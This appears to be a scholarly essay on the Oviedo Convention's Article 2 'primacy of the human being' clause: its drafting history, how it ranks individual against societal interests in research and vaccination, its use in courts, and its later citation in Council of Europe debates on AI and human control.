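# The "primacy of the human being" clause of the Oviedo Convention as a precedent for human-centric AI

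## The clause and how it was drafted

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) is a treaty on protecting people when doctors and scientists apply biology and medicine to them. It is usually called the Oviedo Convention because the Council opened it for signature in Oviedo, Spain, on 4 April that year. Article 2, headed "Primacy of the human being", is one sentence that places "the interests and welfare of the human being" above "the sole interest of society or science". In French the second phrase begins "le seul intérêt", meaning the interest of society or science alone, so the sentence leaves those interests some weight.

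Writers on artificial intelligence refer to the primacy clause because it resembles an early, binding statement that technology exists to serve people. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly cited it in a 2017 recommendation on AI. But the clause ranks the individual above society and science without mentioning machines, and it is not obvious that this also ranks humans above machines, or human decisions above automated ones. The origin of the wording and the alternatives the drafters rejected help to settle how far the clause can be extended.

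### The treaty and its reach

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1949 that now has 46 member states. It is "quite distinct" from the European Union, as its *Information document concerning the CDBI* (2003) states. Member governments make decisions through the Committee of Ministers, while national parliamentarians sit in the Parliamentary Assembly, which makes non-binding recommendations to states. The organisation's treaties bind only the states that ratify them.

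The Oviedo Convention came into force on 1 December 1999, and the Council of Europe describes it as the first international treaty in its field. About thirty states have ratified it. Germany and the United Kingdom have never signed it, for opposite reasons. German officials regarded the text as weaker than German law on embryos and on research with people who cannot consent, whereas British law lets scientists create embryos for research, which Article 18 prohibits. The primacy clause binds neither country, so describing it as settled European law needs qualification.

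The drafters wrote the treaty as a framework convention, in which the main text sets out general principles and separate protocols add detailed rules. The Council of Europe's *Preliminary Draft Agenda/Draft Order of Business* (2026) lists four protocols, on human cloning, organ transplantation, biomedical research and genetic testing, none of which concerns AI. The primacy clause is short partly because it belongs to the opening chapter of general provisions, and the drafters expected the detail to come elsewhere.

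The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) accompanies the treaty. Jean Michaud, the French chairman of the committee that drafted the Convention, prepared the report's first version. By its own terms the report is "not an authoritative interpretation", but it draws on the drafting discussions and lawyers use it as a guide. Its remark on the Convention's title bears directly on AI. The phrase "application of biology and medicine" restricts the Convention to human medicine and biology, and the drafters preferred it to "life sciences", which they thought too broad.

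### From Helsinki to Oviedo

The idea is older than the treaty and began as a rule for doctors. In *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously*, the bioethicist Różyńska (2021) traces it to the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of ethics for research on human beings. The Association added the principle when it first revised the Declaration, in Tokyo in 1975, both as a basic principle for all biomedical research and as a rule for non-therapeutic research, which offers participants no medical benefit. Both provisions remained unchanged until 2000.

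Różyńska also explains that the principle was meant to keep physician-researchers from sacrificing a patient's health for a result that might help others. Early versions of the Declaration extended the ethics of clinical care to research, so a physician who ran a trial still owed each participant a physician's care. The sentence mentions only science and society because those were the interests that might be put ahead of the participant's.

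The Council of Europe's drafters took the clause from Recommendation R (90) 3 on medical research on human beings, which the Committee of Ministers adopted in 1990. They also openly acknowledged drawing on the Declaration of Helsinki. But the wording changed from one text to the next, and it has continued to change in later documents.

| Text | Who comes first | Force | Ranked below |
|---|---|---|---|
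| Declaration of Helsinki, 1975 | The research subject | "must always prevail" | "the interest of science and society" |
| Oviedo Convention, 1997 | The human being | "shall prevail" | "the sole interest of society or science" |
| UNESCO Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, 2005 | The individual | "should have priority" | "the sole interest of science or society" |
| Declaration of Helsinki, 2024 | The individual research participant | "can never take precedence" (of the aims of research) | The aims of research |

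The Oviedo drafters made two changes that matter. They replaced the research subject with the human being, which widened the rule from clinical trials to all of medicine. They also dropped "always" and added "sole", a word absent from every version of Helsinki that Różyńska collects, which softened the rule. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, kept "sole" but weakened the verb to "should", which fits a declaration that creates no legal duties. The 2024 revision of Helsinki is close to its 2013 predecessor but replaces "subjects" with "participants".

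In 2008 the World Medical Association wrote that the well-being of the research subject must take precedence over "all other interests", and the European Union's 2014 regulation on clinical trials has a similar phrase. This wording would suit an argument about AI much better than the Oviedo clause does, because it would include interests such as a company's profits or the efficiency of an automated system. But it protects only people in medical research. Someone who wants a general rule about people and technology therefore has to choose between the Oviedo clause, which protects human beings in general but names fewer competing interests, and a broader phrase that applies only to research subjects.

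### What the drafters debated

Work on the treaty began in June 1990, when European justice ministers meeting in Istanbul asked for a study of a possible framework convention. The Parliamentary Assembly backed the idea in 1991, and in September of that year the Committee of Ministers ordered a draft. Government delegations negotiated it in the Steering Committee on Bioethics. In March 1992 the committee set up a smaller working party of experts, which prepared the texts between sessions.

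The committee's secretariat later gathered the relevant parts of the meeting reports, article by article, in the Council of Europe's *Travaux préparatoires de la Convention* (2000). The document is in French, and the English wording given here is a translation. It summarizes the discussions, seldom identifies speakers, and often gives a decision without the reasons. The entry on Article 2 is little more than a page long.

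In November 1992, the committee discussed whether the individual's interest should prevail over society's at all, and kept the article as it was. The record of who doubted the principle, and why, is lost.

In April 1993 the committee accepted the substance of the article but passed a drafting suggestion to the working party: to replace the "good of the human being" with the "primacy of the human being". The French word for "good" was *bien*, which also covers "welfare". The working party rejected the suggestion in early June. Its experts defended *bien* as an ethical concept, the opposite here of *mauvais* (bad) and not of *mal* (evil, or harm). One expert then added that the good of the human being was the drafters' objective, whereas "primacy" positioned the human being in relation to other species.

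This is the only remark in the entry on Article 2 that compares humans with anything non-human. It gives some support to reading the clause as a statement of human superiority, because it shows that one participant in the drafting understood "primacy" that way. But this expert thought the article was about something other than ranking species and offered that reading as a reason to avoid the word. The working party did avoid it.

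At the same June meeting, the working party also decided that the Explanatory Report should make clear that the treaty covered human biology, and excluded animal and plant biology except where these concerned human beings. A clause about the standing of humans among the species would have been odd in such a treaty. When the experts did discuss other species, as in December 1992, they were worried about hybrids, and wanted genetic manipulation to preserve the human species without combining it with others. The Council of Europe's commentary likewise treats the human species as something that genetics might put at risk, and does not rank it against a rival. The entry on Article 2 records no mention of computers, although the Convention's preamble cites the Council's 1981 treaty on the automatic processing of personal data.

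The delegations argued at length about whether the term "human being" included embryos. Some wanted the text or the commentary to say explicitly that it did; others feared that the treaty would then seem to forbid abortion. In July 1993 the committee gave up on defining either "human being" or "person". Article 1 therefore protects the dignity and identity of all "human beings" while it guarantees rights to "everyone", and national law decides who counts as "everyone". The primacy clause uses the broader term, "human being". Its breadth results from a disagreement over the beginning of life and is not evidence of a considered view of what distinguishes humans from other things.

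### General, but not about dignity

The next challenge was at the end of 1993, when a delegate pointed out that the sentence came from a recommendation on medical research and proposed moving it to the article on research. The working party refused in January 1994 because the article that already contained the sentence applied generally, not only to research.

The strongest support in the drafting record for extending the clause to new fields is that experts who knew it began as a research rule chose to give it a wider scope, after someone had offered them the narrow option. But in January 1994, "general" meant general within the treaty's own subject, the applications of biology and medicine. An AI system that reads scans or allocates hospital beds plausibly falls within that scope, but one that screens job applicants does not, so applying the clause to it means arguing by analogy.

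In April 1994 the committee swapped the order of "society" and "science", and one delegation objected to the word "interest". It argued that taking part in research that brings a person no medical benefit is not in that person's interest, but need not offend their dignity if the research meets certain conditions. The delegation therefore proposed that "the good and the dignity" of the human being should prevail. The problem it raised was real, because a rule that puts the participant's interests first, read literally, seems to forbid research that the rest of the treaty allows.

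The committee acknowledged the proposal's value but rejected it in order to follow the wording of Helsinki. That was a weak reason to keep a word the committee had just heard was confusing, and its draft already departed from Helsinki by including "sole". To address the confusion, the committee decided that the Explanatory Report should make clear that Article 2 was not meant to prohibit research on healthy people, but the two paragraphs on Article 2 in the published report contain no such statement.

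Statements of human-centric AI, the principle that AI should serve human beings and respect their dignity and rights, usually give dignity a prominent place. Dignity is in the Convention's title and in Article 1, and the Council of Europe's commentary calls it "the essential value to be upheld". But the committee declined to put the word in the primacy clause, so Article 1 is the better citation for a rule on dignity.

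### How "primacy" came back

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe saw a first full draft in 1994. In its opinion, *Draft bioethics convention* (1995), the Assembly asked for a thorough review and listed sixteen amendments, none of them to Article 2. In June 1995 the steering committee split the old article in two, and the first paragraph became the present Article 2. The other part probably concerned restrictions on the rights in the Convention, since the working party had debated a national-security exception under the same article a year earlier. If so, the rule and its exceptions were once in the same article.

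The rejected word was back by September 1996. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1996), which comments on the draft that the committee had approved on 7 June, gives Article 2 the title "Primacy of the human being". The heading was therefore added at some point in the three years after the working party had refused it. A likely occasion is the split of June 1995, when the paragraph became an article of its own and needed a title, but this is a guess. The preparatory work contains no decision on the heading and no answer to the expert who had objected.

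French law offers a parallel from the same years. In March 1992, the month the Oviedo working party was formed, the French government introduced a bill to write general principles on the human body into the Civil Code. According to the Sénat's report, the bill aimed to secure respect for the dignity of the person and to protect the genetic heritage and, through it, the human species. It became law in July 1994, and under the new Article 16 of the Code the law "ensures the primacy of the person". The legislators did not specify what the person has primacy over, which makes Article 16 a more promising text than Article 2 for someone who wants to set people above machines. However, it is the law of only one country and appears in a chapter on respect for the human body. There is no evidence that the French phrase influenced the Oviedo heading, though the dates make it possible.

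The Assembly also proposed new wording for the sentence, and its English version matches the treaty's word for word. The change seems to have been small, from "society *and* science" to "society *or* science". Liechtenstein's delegate quoted Article 2 with "and" when the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention in November 1996, presumably from the older draft. With "or", neither interest is enough by itself to override the individual.

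In its *Projet de convention pour la protection des droits de l'homme* (1996), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had suggested *bien-être* (well-being) for the French text. The drafters adopted the Assembly's "or" but kept *bien*, the word that the experts had defended in 1993. *Bien* is therefore in the French sentence that binds states, while "primacy" appears only in the title above it. A title can help a court interpret an article, but it does not add society's machines to a list that contains only society and science.

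## What the clause requires when interests conflict

Article 2 ranks two sets of interests in one sentence and mentions no exceptions. Anyone who applies it has to know whose interests count, how much priority they have and what can override them. The main guide is the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997), which has only two short paragraphs on the article. In the report's notes on the preamble, the drafters explained more fully how they meant the ranking to work.

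### The terms of the ranking

The drafters never defined "human being". *The biogenetical revolution of the Council of Europe* (Nawrot, 2018) says this leaves states a margin of appreciation, a legal term for room to decide for themselves. The Council of Europe explains "the human being", which could also mean humanity as a whole, as "the individual". The clause therefore protects each person separately, and the interests it ranks below that person's are largely those of other people. Różyńska notes a similar ambiguity in early versions of the Declaration of Helsinki, where "the subject" could mean the participants as a group. On that reading, great care for some participants could make up for little care for others.

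The Council of Europe names three levels of concern behind the Convention: the individual, society and the human species. Individuals need protection from the misuse of science, so the treaty restricts interference with the body, trade in body parts and genetic testing. Society matters because people share laws and ethical principles, and because the community has to endorse uses of new techniques. The species is a concern because genetic techniques can change what people pass on to their descendants.

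The Convention does not place the individual's interests above every other concern. Article 2 ranks them only against the interests of society, and Article 13 puts concern for the species first by forbidding any attempt to modify the genome of descendants, even to spare a future child a disease.

"Interests and welfare" covers more than health. Różyńska observes that someone who joins a trial with no prospect of medical benefit may want to earn money, help people with a particular disease or repay past care. Piasecki, Waligora and Dranseika (2014), in *Non-beneficial pediatric research*, likewise treat the best interests of a consenting adult as broader than medical ones. This largely answers the delegate who objected in 1994 that research without medical benefit is not in a participant's interest. The answer does not extend to infants or people with advanced dementia, whose interests others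 usually define in medical terms.

The drafters explained that the individual's interests "must in principle take precedence" when they conflict with those of society or science. "In principle" leaves room for exceptions, even though the clause's verb, "prevail", sounds absolute. The drafters added that society's interests come immediately after the individual's, but did not say how a small individual interest compares with a large social one. If the order were strict, one patient's mildest discomfort would outweigh a cure for thousands. The treaty's rules on research show that the drafters did not intend this.

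They explained in the same passage that "sole" is there so that nobody neglects society and science. The word also permits a narrower reading, in which the clause applies only when an act serves society or science and does nothing for the person affected. On that reading, the clause would never apply to a treatment that helped both the patient and the public. The central case would be research that offers its participants nothing, which is awkward because the treaty permits some research of that kind.

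"Sole" also resembles the "merely" in Immanuel Kant's principle that one should never treat a person merely as a means. Kant's principle allows people to make use of one another, as a patient uses a doctor, provided they also respect each other as persons. A Kantian reading of Article 2 would let research serve society on the same condition. The bioethicist Robert Andorno, whom Różyńska quotes, gives this reading some support. He derives the primacy of the human being from dignity and writes that science should not reduce people to "mere instruments".

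But Kant's "merely" describes how someone treats a person, whereas "sole" describes the competing interest. The drafters' explanation also counts against the Kantian reading, since they wanted the word to protect society's interests from neglect. The Kantian idea does appear in the Explanatory Report, but in the notes on Article 17, where the Council of Europe justifies strict limits on some research as avoiding "an instrumentalisation of these persons contrary to their dignity". Article 17 is therefore better authority for the Kantian idea than the word "sole".

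### When society may come first

The drafters accepted that the general interest takes priority "only in very precise situations", and referred to Article 26 for these. Under that article, a state may restrict the treaty's rights and protections by law where this is necessary in a democratic society for public safety, the prevention of crime, public health or the rights and freedoms of others. The Council of Europe's examples are isolating a patient with a serious infectious disease, confining someone whose mental disorder makes them a danger to others, ordering a test to establish parentage, and using DNA to identify people in a criminal investigation.

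The drafters partly modelled Article 26 on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's general human rights treaty of 1950. They left out several of Article 8's grounds for restricting rights, including national security, morals and the economic well-being of the country. Article 26 does not list scientific progress as a ground either. It therefore lets a government restrict a patient's rights in order to stop an epidemic, but not to save money or speed up research.

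The second paragraph of Article 26 lists provisions that no state may restrict on these grounds, including the rules on research and the ban on financial gain from the human body. Article 2 is not on the list, which suggests that states may depart from the primacy of the individual. The drafters confirm this by referring to Article 26 in their explanation of Article 2.

Society's interest prevails over a quarantined patient's, whichever article lawyers regard as restricted, so it matters little in practice whether Article 2 grants a right that a state could restrict or only states a principle. Article 2 still affects how to read the exception in Article 26, because the Council of Europe states that all the articles "must be interpreted in this light". A court should therefore read a doubtful exception narrowly.

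### Research on people who cannot consent

Research on infants, people with dementia or patients in a coma is a harder test. The rules on research are on the protected list, so Article 26 cannot explain a conflict between them and the primacy clause. Article 17 begins with the rule that research on people who cannot consent must have the potential to benefit their health. Its second paragraph lifts that requirement in exceptional cases, under these conditions:

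- The study aims at a significant gain in understanding the person's condition, and eventually at helping that person or others of the same age or with the same disorder.
- Researchers could not get comparable results from people who are able to consent.
- A representative or an authorised body agrees, and the participant does not object.
- The risk and the burden are both minimal.

According to Piasecki and colleagues, the 2005 protocol on biomedical research defines minimal risk as at most "a very slight and temporary negative impact" on health. The Council of Europe suggests that taking a single blood sample from a child would generally qualify as minimal risk. The protocol does not let researchers exceed that level in return for a greater benefit.

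The drafters defended the exception by arguing that a complete ban would make progress against diseases of childhood and old age impossible. This argument appeals to the interests of science and future patients, which Article 2 puts second. Piasecki and colleagues therefore find an "inner tension" in the treaty. They distinguish a strong version of the primacy principle, which requires research to be in the participant's best interests, from a weak version, which requires only that research not expose the participant to undue, serious risk. Article 17 is compatible only with the weak version.

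Some ethicists have tried to reconcile such research with the strong version. Paul Litton argues that every child is better off in a society that permits non-beneficial research on children than in one that bans it. He also argues that the Kantian objection applies to parents who refuse on principle to enrol their child while relying on treatments tested on others, because they use other people's children merely as means. David Wendler argues that contributing to science can make a child's life better, and that the child may later embrace that contribution.

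Piasecki and colleagues reply to Litton that some children stay healthy and never need the new treatments, while a few face a very small risk of dying in the research. They reply to Wendler that people with permanent dementia, or children whose illness prevents them from developing, will never be able to embrace their contribution. They conclude that this research is exploitation, though of a kind that can be justified, and that ethical codes should not disguise the fact.

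Their weak version also explains what "prevail" can mean in practice. For consenting adults, Article 16 requires that the risks not be disproportionate to the potential benefits of the research, so a larger benefit can justify a larger risk. For people who cannot consent, Article 17 requires that the risk stay minimal however valuable the study is, and their objection is always decisive. Society's interest can justify taking a child's blood sample but nothing much worse, even in a public emergency, because the exceptions allowed by Article 26 do not extend to Article 17. No amount of benefit to others can therefore override certain interests of the individual, though smaller interests can be compromised.

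### Compulsory vaccination

Unlike non-beneficial research, vaccination usually also protects the person who bears the risk. Czech law requires parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. The authorities cannot enforce the duty physically, but they can fine parents, and nursery schools refuse unvaccinated children. In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic*, one application came from a parent who had been fined, and the other five concerned children whom nursery schools had turned away (Toebes, 2021, *Introductory Note to Vavřička v. Czech (Eur. Ct. H.R.)*).

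*Court's first judgment on compulsory childhood vaccination* (European Court of Human Rights, 2021) reports that the judges found no violation of the right to respect for private life, by sixteen votes to one. *Mandatory Vaccination during the Period of a Pandemic* (Panagopoulou, 2021) summarises the judges' reasons. Vaccination protects people who cannot be vaccinated for health reasons, and everyone owes them a duty of social solidarity. The policy also served the children's best interests. Because European states disagree about compulsory vaccination, the Court left the Czech authorities wide discretion.

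The Court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Czech Republic has also ratified the Oviedo Convention. The judges quoted four of its articles, on consent, people who cannot consent, compensation and restrictions, but did not include Article 2.

Panagopoulou reconciles compulsory vaccination with the Oviedo Convention through Article 26, which allows a state to restrict informed consent for the sake of public health because consent is not among the provisions it protects from restriction. The word "sole" in the primacy clause offers another way to reconcile them, since a measles vaccine protects the child who receives it as well as classmates, and the duty therefore does not serve society's interest alone. The father in the case had also refused the tetanus vaccine. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so the benefit goes to the vaccinated child, and the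 primacy clause would if anything count against the refusal.

The people who depend on others' immunity are individuals too. Article 2 compares a human being with society and has no rule for a conflict between one human being and another. Describing children who are too ill to be vaccinated as "society" would put their interests second before anyone had weighed them. Article 26 deals with this problem better because it refers to the rights and freedoms of others.

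The clause might have mattered more on the question of compensation. The Czech government told the Court that vaccines caused lifelong harm in at most six cases a year for every 100,000 vaccinated newborns. Until new legislation in 2020, Czech law provided no compensation for harm that occurred after 2013. A state that puts the individual first has reason to compensate the few people it injures through a measure that benefits everyone. The Italian Constitutional Court required such compensation in 1990 under Italy's constitution, when it struck down a polio vaccination law that did not provide it. In 2015 the Czech Constitutional Court urged legislators to consider state liability, citing Article 24 of the Oviedo Convention, which deals with compensation.

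### The clause in court

Judges in other cases have also relied on more specific provisions. Georgios Serghides, a judge of the European Court of Human Rights, reviewed the case law in a 2017 talk, published as *The Oviedo Convention in the case-law of the European Court* (Serghides, 2019). He calls Article 2 "an extremely important interpretative rule" that the Court "may also use" when it doubts whether a restriction on a right should apply, but Article 2 did not decide any of the judgments he discusses.

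One reason is that the Court has no power to apply the Oviedo Convention. It can give advisory opinions on the treaty's meaning, but individuals cannot request them or sue under the treaty. The Court can still draw on the treaty when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. According to Serghides, it commonly quotes the relevant articles among the international materials without discussing them further.

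The European Court of Human Rights quoted Article 2 in *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015). A woman wanted to donate embryos from her fertility treatment to research after her partner's death, and Italian law forbade it. The Court upheld the ban because states have wide discretion on such questions. Article 2 could have supported either side. The woman could have set her own interests against the state's, and the government could have appealed to the embryos' interests if embryos are human beings, a question the drafters had chosen to leave open.

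Article 1 has had more influence than Article 2. In *V.C. v. Slovakia* (2011), doctors had sterilised a Roma woman without her informed consent. The judges assessed the facts in light of the dignity and integrity that Article 1 protects, and found a violation. The Convention's drafters also cited Article 1, without mentioning Article 2, when they explained why freedom of research has limits.

National courts can apply the Oviedo Convention where it is part of domestic law, and one may have based a ruling on Article 2. But the Council of Europe distinguishes provisions that state individual rights, which courts in many countries can apply directly, from general principles, which may need legislation before courts can apply them. Article 2 reads like a general principle, so it is more likely to support a ruling on consent or compensation than to decide a case alone.

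### Whether the principle has content

If other articles always settle the conflict, the clause may add nothing. The bioethicists Gert Helgesson and Stefan Eriksson argued in 2008 that the primacy principle in general adds nothing. According to Różyńska, they considered five possible meanings of the principle and rejected them all. Similar problems arise in the Oviedo Convention.

| Possible meaning | Helgesson and Eriksson's objection | The problem in the Oviedo Convention |
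|---|---|---|
| Taking part must benefit participants, or at least not harm their interests overall | Implausible or inconsistent with other rules | Article 17 allows some research with a small risk and no direct benefit |
| Researchers must respect participants as ends in themselves | Open to the same objection, and also redundant | Article 1 already protects dignity |
| Studies must meet the minimum standards in existing rules | Redundant | Articles 16 and 17 already set standards |
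| The research system as a whole must leave each individual better off than no research would | Implausible or inconsistent with other rules | No article on research requires this comparison |
| Participants or their representatives decide whether taking part is in their interest | Redundant | The treaty already requires consent or authorisation |

Helgesson and Eriksson concluded that the principle is "a vacuous figure of speech" and that codes of research ethics should drop it. Różyńska objects that they never explain where the five readings come from, so they may have refuted a straw man. She assumes that the people who wrote so many codes had a reason to keep the principle for over forty years.

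That assumption cannot refute the charge that the principle is empty, because a phrase can also survive out of habit. She leaves drafting debates aside because, she says, researchers do not read them. But lawyers interpreting a treaty may consult them, and the Oviedo committee kept the disputed word "interest" to follow Helsinki. Her approach is more useful as a search for the best meaning the principle could have, and she finds three rules in the principle.

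Under Różyńska's rule of interpretation, when a regulation has more than one possible meaning, an ethics committee should choose the one that best protects the participant. For example, a committee unsure whether a second blood sample still counts as a minimal burden for a child would take the stricter view. The rule applies to the treaty with little change, because the Council of Europe instructs readers to interpret every article in the light of the primacy principle, including those on treatment and transplants. Różyńska's rule is somewhat stronger than that instruction, since it always requires the most protective reading.

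Under the procedural rule, committee members reviewing a study must give the effects on participants the first and most serious consideration, and measure the risks where possible. Their written opinion must explain which interests they considered and how they weighed them against those of science and society. The rule does not determine the result. Różyńska derives it from the principle's position in the 1975 Declaration of Helsinki, in the paragraph on assessing risks and benefits. The treaty instead puts the principle in its opening chapter and requires independent review in Article 16. Różyńska finds that the clause's two main roles in the Council of Europe's texts are protection and interpretation, not procedure.

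Under the substantive rule, a committee must reject research on people who could consent but have not, and research that imposes unacceptable risks, however much it would benefit society. Różyńska bases this rule on the 1975 Declaration, which stated the principle twice. Drafters presumably do not repeat themselves without a reason, so the second statement must have had a separate function. That argument does not apply to the treaty, which states the principle only once. Until 2000, the Declaration also barred non-therapeutic research on people unable to consent, whereas the treaty permits some of it.

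Article 17 nevertheless sets a limit of the kind Różyńska describes. The weak point of her rule is the word "unacceptable", because she doesn't say how to set the threshold or who should set it. A committee would have to find the limit elsewhere.

Helgesson and Eriksson's verdict is still too harsh for the Oviedo clause, because the drafters explicitly meant it to guide the interpretation of other articles. This could matter for healthy adult volunteers. Article 16 requires the risk to them to be in proportion to the potential benefits of the research. Alone, that might let a researcher expose a consenting adult to a serious risk of death in a trial that could save thousands. A committee that reads Article 16 in the light of Article 2 has grounds to refuse, because Article 2 gives priority to the volunteer's welfare as well as their interests. Critics could reply that Article 4 already rules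 out such a trial by making doctors' professional duties binding, but Article 4 covers health professionals, and the scientist or company behind a trial may not be one.

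## Where the clause has been cited on AI

Courts have made little use of Article 2, but politicians and legal scholars have quoted it in debates about AI. The best-known citation is in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's Recommendation 2102 (2017), *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. Paragraph 4 quotes the primacy clause, and paragraph 9.3 states that any AI system must remain under human control. Different committees wrote the two paragraphs, so the second does not necessarily follow from the first.

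### How Article 2 entered Recommendation 2102

The Assembly's committee on culture, science, education and media drafted the recommendation. Its rapporteur, the French parliamentarian Jean-Yves Le Déaut (2017), wrote a report under the same title with help from two experts at the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies how technology affects society. The committee adopted the draft unanimously on 22 March 2017. The draft mentioned the Oviedo Convention only in a passage welcoming a conference planned for the treaty's twentieth anniversary, and did not refer to Article 2.

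Le Déaut observed that bioethics treaties had mostly dealt with techniques that work inside the body, while newer devices such as social robots affect people's minds and relationships from outside it. He therefore suggested extending "some" of the Convention's principles beyond biomedicine, but did not specify which.

The Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights chose to quote Article 2. Its rapporteur, the Latvian parliamentarian Boriss Cilevičs (2017), wrote an opinion on the draft, and the committee approved the opinion on 25 April, three days before the final vote. The first of the opinion's four amendments inserted a paragraph with the quotation. Cilevičs called this amendment "self-explanatory", so the only explanation is in the memorandum attached to the opinion.

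There he admitted that lawyers had very little expertise on AI, and named two Council of Europe treaties as directly relevant: the Oviedo Convention and Convention 108, the 1981 treaty on the automatic processing of personal data. He described the primacy clause as "especially relevant in the field of care robots", where it raised the question of a right to choose between human contact and a robot's assistance. Replacing human contact completely with robots, he added, might even breach Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment.

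Cilevičs did not explain how Article 2 leads to a right to human contact, but a speech in the plenary debate suggests an argument. The Swiss member Raphaël Comte warned that an ageing population and rising costs make it tempting to replace carers with machines. Society's interest in cheaper care would then conflict with an elderly person's interest in company, which is the kind of conflict the clause was written for. The robot has no interests of its own in this argument and is only a way for society to save money.

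The same argument could favour a machine. Le Déaut mentioned Robear, a Japanese robot that lifts patients out of bed, and robots that help elderly people dress or bathe without relying on others. Someone who would rather have a robot's help in the bath than a stranger's could cite Article 2. Le Déaut wanted to reserve emotional and intimate care for people, which goes further than a right to choose. The clause gives that proposal some support, because Article 2 protects a person's welfare as well as their interests, but the support is weaker because the proposal might override the patient's own preference. Le Déaut feared that vulnerable people might come to regard a robot as a grandchild and neglect their actual families.

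The March draft already included the right to choose human contact. Cilevičs therefore used Article 2 to supply a legal basis for a proposal that the other committee had made without it.

### Where the demand for human control came from

Under paragraph 9.3, every machine, robot and "artificial intelligence artefact" must stay "under human control". People must also be able to withdraw any power they give to a machine that is intelligent solely through its software. The March draft, reprinted in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's compendium of amendments, already contained the demand for human control in identical words as paragraph 8.3. None of the four amendments proposed changing that wording, and the insertion of Article 2 only changed the paragraph's number.

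Le Déaut did not say where he had found this demand, but his report contains two likely sources. He cited a 2015 open letter in which scientists called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". He thought such control was also relevant to courts and other places where AI might make critical decisions. He also reported, under the heading of human dignity, a European research project's recommendation that the user of a care robot should be able to cancel its actions or switch it off. Neither passage refers to the primacy clause.

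Cilevičs came closest to a general rule about people and machines in his third amendment, on accountability. Under it, the creators, owners and managers of an AI system remain accountable for human rights violations even if no human ordered the harmful act. He was responding partly to the European Parliament, which had asked the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots. He presented the rule as his own legal view, before turning to the Oviedo Convention, and did not base it on Article 2. The other two amendments urged governments to finish modernising Convention 108 and repeated an earlier call against automated targeted killings.

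One phrase in the final text could link the clause to the demand for human control. In paragraph 8, the Assembly asks the Council's bodies to study how intelligent devices challenge human rights "in the light of the above", which now includes Article 2. But this phrase was in the draft before anyone added the clause. The demand for human control comes in the next paragraph, which begins with "Moreover" and introduces a separate list of subjects for guidelines. The recommendation is compatible with the view that human control follows from human primacy, but the Assembly did not state that view.

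The members did not discuss it either. According to the record of the debate, *Eighteenth sitting* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2017), the culture committee had unanimously approved all four amendments, and the Assembly adopted them together when nobody objected. The recommendation then passed by 43 votes to none. The Assembly had more than 300 members, but the vote was on a Friday, and the presiding officer regretted the poor attendance.

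Several speakers praised the Oviedo Convention, and the Spanish member Roca invoked it when he called for agreed limits on the internet, big data and biomedicine. None of them mentioned Article 2, including Cilevičs, who spoke about accountability. Comte, who used *Frankenstein* as an illustration, came closest to the language of human-centric AI when he said that "the machine should serve the human being, and not the reverse". Members evidently held this idea without relying on a treaty on medicine, so similar wording in later texts on AI is poor evidence that their drafters had the clause in mind.

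### The governments' reply

In its October 2017 reply, the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe agreed with the recommendation's "general thrust". It cited the Oviedo Convention in connection with the anniversary conference and referred to Article 28, on public debate about developments in biology and medicine. It did not cite Article 2 or respond to the demand for human control.

The ministers also approached care robots differently from Cilevičs. They stressed that people with disabilities should have access to the robots and benefit from them without discrimination. They referred the Assembly's concerns about the care of elderly people to the Steering Committee for Human Rights, a body of government experts. They endorsed freedom of choice for people with disabilities in general terms, but did not take up the proposed right to human contact.

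The steering committee had already commented on the recommendation in June, in the Council of Europe's *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102(2017)* (2017). It mentioned the Convention's anniversary but not the primacy clause. It also endorsed comments by the Committee on Bioethics, the group most familiar with Article 2. The Council classed those comments as restricted. They may have discussed the clause, but the ministers' reply does not mention it.

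The closest the reply came to discussing human oversight was in an appendix by the Council's data protection experts. They described a proposed right under which an institution could not base a decision that significantly affects someone solely on automated processing without taking that person's views into account. The right was part of the planned revision of Convention 108, so by the end of 2017 the Council was developing a rule on automated decisions from a treaty other than the Oviedo Convention.

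### Mantelero's derivation of AI principles

Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has tried more systematically to connect Article 2 with AI. In 2019 the Council of Europe set up a committee to examine whether an AI treaty was feasible. In *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments* (2020), Mantelero advised the committee on what existing treaties could contribute. He developed the analysis for data protection and health in a book chapter, *Regulating AI within the Human Rights Framework* (2020).

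He maps the treaties in each field, along with the non-binding guidance that implements them, and identifies their main principles. He then adapts each principle to AI and compares the fields to find what they have in common. This method relies on the assumption that the general principles of human rights treaties should underpin all human activities, including the development of AI. The assumption lets Article 2, a rule from a treaty on medicine, apply outside medicine. Anyone who rejects the assumption needs a separate reason to treat AI like biomedicine, such as Le Déaut's point that devices outside the body can now affect people as deeply as those inside it.

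For the committee's paper, Mantelero also surveyed the Council's departments in February 2020 about the principles that should guide AI. Non-discrimination came first with fifteen mentions, and human control received seven. The primacy of the human being does not appear in the published tally, though some officials may have expressed a similar idea in other words. Mantelero warned that open-ended questions and overlapping categories limited the results. He drew primacy from his reading of the legal texts, not from the survey, when he included it in his list of principles.

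The chapter has sections on primacy under both data protection and health, and a section on human control under data protection only.

| Principle | Field | What it requires of AI | Main sources he gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primacy of the human being | Data protection | Systems must serve mankind and respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The Oviedo Convention as the only express statement; human dignity in Convention 108+; non-binding texts |
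| Primacy of the human being | Health | Better performance and efficiency must not override people's interests and welfare | Article 2 of the Oviedo Convention; the Council's 2019 guidelines on AI and data protection |
| Human control and oversight | Data protection | People must have meaningful control over AI's effects, and a say in automated decisions that significantly affect them | Convention 108+; the 2019 guidelines; paragraph 9.3 of Recommendation 2102 |

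Convention 108+ is the modernised version of the data protection treaty, which the Committee of Ministers adopted in 2018.

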